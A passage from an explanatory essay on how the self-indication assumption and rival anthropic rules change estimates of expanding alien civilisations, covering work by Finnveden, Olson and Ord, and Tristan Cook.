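*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Lukas Finnveden, 2019) uses the same kind of reasoning to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. In its opening illustration, the observable universe has about 10²² stars, and civilisations appear once per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars. The first rate would produce a trillion civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. The second would produce about 100, which is consistent with an empty sky. SIA favours the second rate over the third by a factor of 10¹⁰, so the best estimate is close to the highest rate consistent with an empty sky.

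His full model gives each Earth-like planet a median chance of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ of producing a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. He calculates that about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets were close enough and old enough for such a civilisation to have reached us by now. Multiplying these gives about 0.7 expected arrivals, so there was roughly an even chance that none would have reached us.

Finnveden finds that, on average, other civilisations would already hold 95% of the space that travellers from Earth could reach by the time the travellers arrived. If we never left Earth, others would eventually settle about two-thirds of the remaining 5%. The Milky Way is part of that 5%, since nobody has settled it yet, so two-thirds is a rough guide to the chance that outsiders would fill our galaxy after us. The figure is probably too low, because it gives more weight to scenarios with more unclaimed space,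 and those have the fewest aliens.

These estimates do not answer Grace's argument, because Finnveden excludes the largest late filters by assuming that at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands. He does this to concentrate on cases in which human choices might matter more. If nobody can ever leave their own star, those choices will have little effect on the long-term future of the universe.

Finnveden does not accept SIA and instead prefers *anthropic decision theory*, which leaves probabilities unchanged but treats a choice as being made by every copy of the chooser. If civilisations are 10¹⁰ times as common, 10¹⁰ times as many copies make each choice. People who want to maximise the total amount of good should therefore act exactly as if they believed SIA, while those who care about the average should not.

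### Slower spacecraft and a lower chance of survival

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), the physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord turn SIA into formulas for two quantities: the chance *q* that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand, and the top speed *v* at which it can do so. In their formulas, SIA divides the weight of each possible value of *q* by *q*, and of each speed by *v*³, because low values of either leave more empty space in which civilisations like ours can arise. Speed is cubed because the volume a civilisation occupies grows with the cube of its speed.

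Suppose someone thinks *q*, the chance of expansion, is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, which gives an average of 25.5%. Dividing the probability of each value by *q* makes the lower value 50 times as likely as the higher one, and the average falls to about 2%.

We can't assume this happens because civilisations peacefully choose to stay at home. If *q* is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of wanting to expand, SIA lowers both in the same way. Olson and Ord show that this holds for any number of independent obstacles, as long as every civilisation faces them. Their *q* also covers expansion by machines, which would fill space just as surely as people would, so a low *q* makes an expansionist AI unlikely too.

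Olson and Ord imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one implying that spacecraft can reach at most 10% of light speed and the other 90%. Under SIA, the listener should become 99.9% sure of the lower limit. Olson and Ord propose this as a test of SIA. If engineers find that very fast spacecraft are practical, that would cast doubt on SIA, and therefore on the extra risk of extinction it implies.

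An empty sky weakens the prediction about speed, because slow civilisations would be common and easy to see. If a search could detect a fraction *F* of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, and found none, the divisor changes from *v*³ to

*v*³ + *F*(1 − *v*³)

| Share of expanding civilisations the search could detect | Chance of the lower speed limit after finding none |
|---|---|
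| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Olson and Ord do not estimate how much existing surveys could have detected. If it is half, SIA makes only a weak prediction about spacecraft speed, so fast spacecraft would be poor evidence against it. The prediction about *q* stays the same whether or not a search finds anyone. Only our own successful expansion would restore the original estimate, and we would no longer need the estimate by then.

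### How much the rule matters

Tristan Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk applies both rules to the same data. Under SSA, it produced the 85% chance that no expanding civilisations will appear in the part of the universe we could affect, and under SIA, the near certainty that many will. In the simulated world that best fits the evidence, about 2.5% of civilisations at our stage go on to expand. Cook describes this as an example of the SIA doomsday argument, but 2.5% is far higher than the one in 10 billion that would follow if half of Hanson's filter were ahead of us.

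SIA therefore makes it less likely that anything from Earth will spread, but if expansion is possible at all, it also makes it more likely that someone else will fill the galaxy.

Someone unsure which rule to use can average the results, weighted by their confidence in each rule. In the comparison that allowed for a universal barrier, SIA gave a 99% chance that 1,000 other civilisations had existed, while SSA with only our stage in the reference class would leave the chance at 9%, the estimate based on the silent sky alone. Equal confidence in the two rules gives 54%. Even a 10% chance that SIA is right would still double the silent-sky estimate to 18%.
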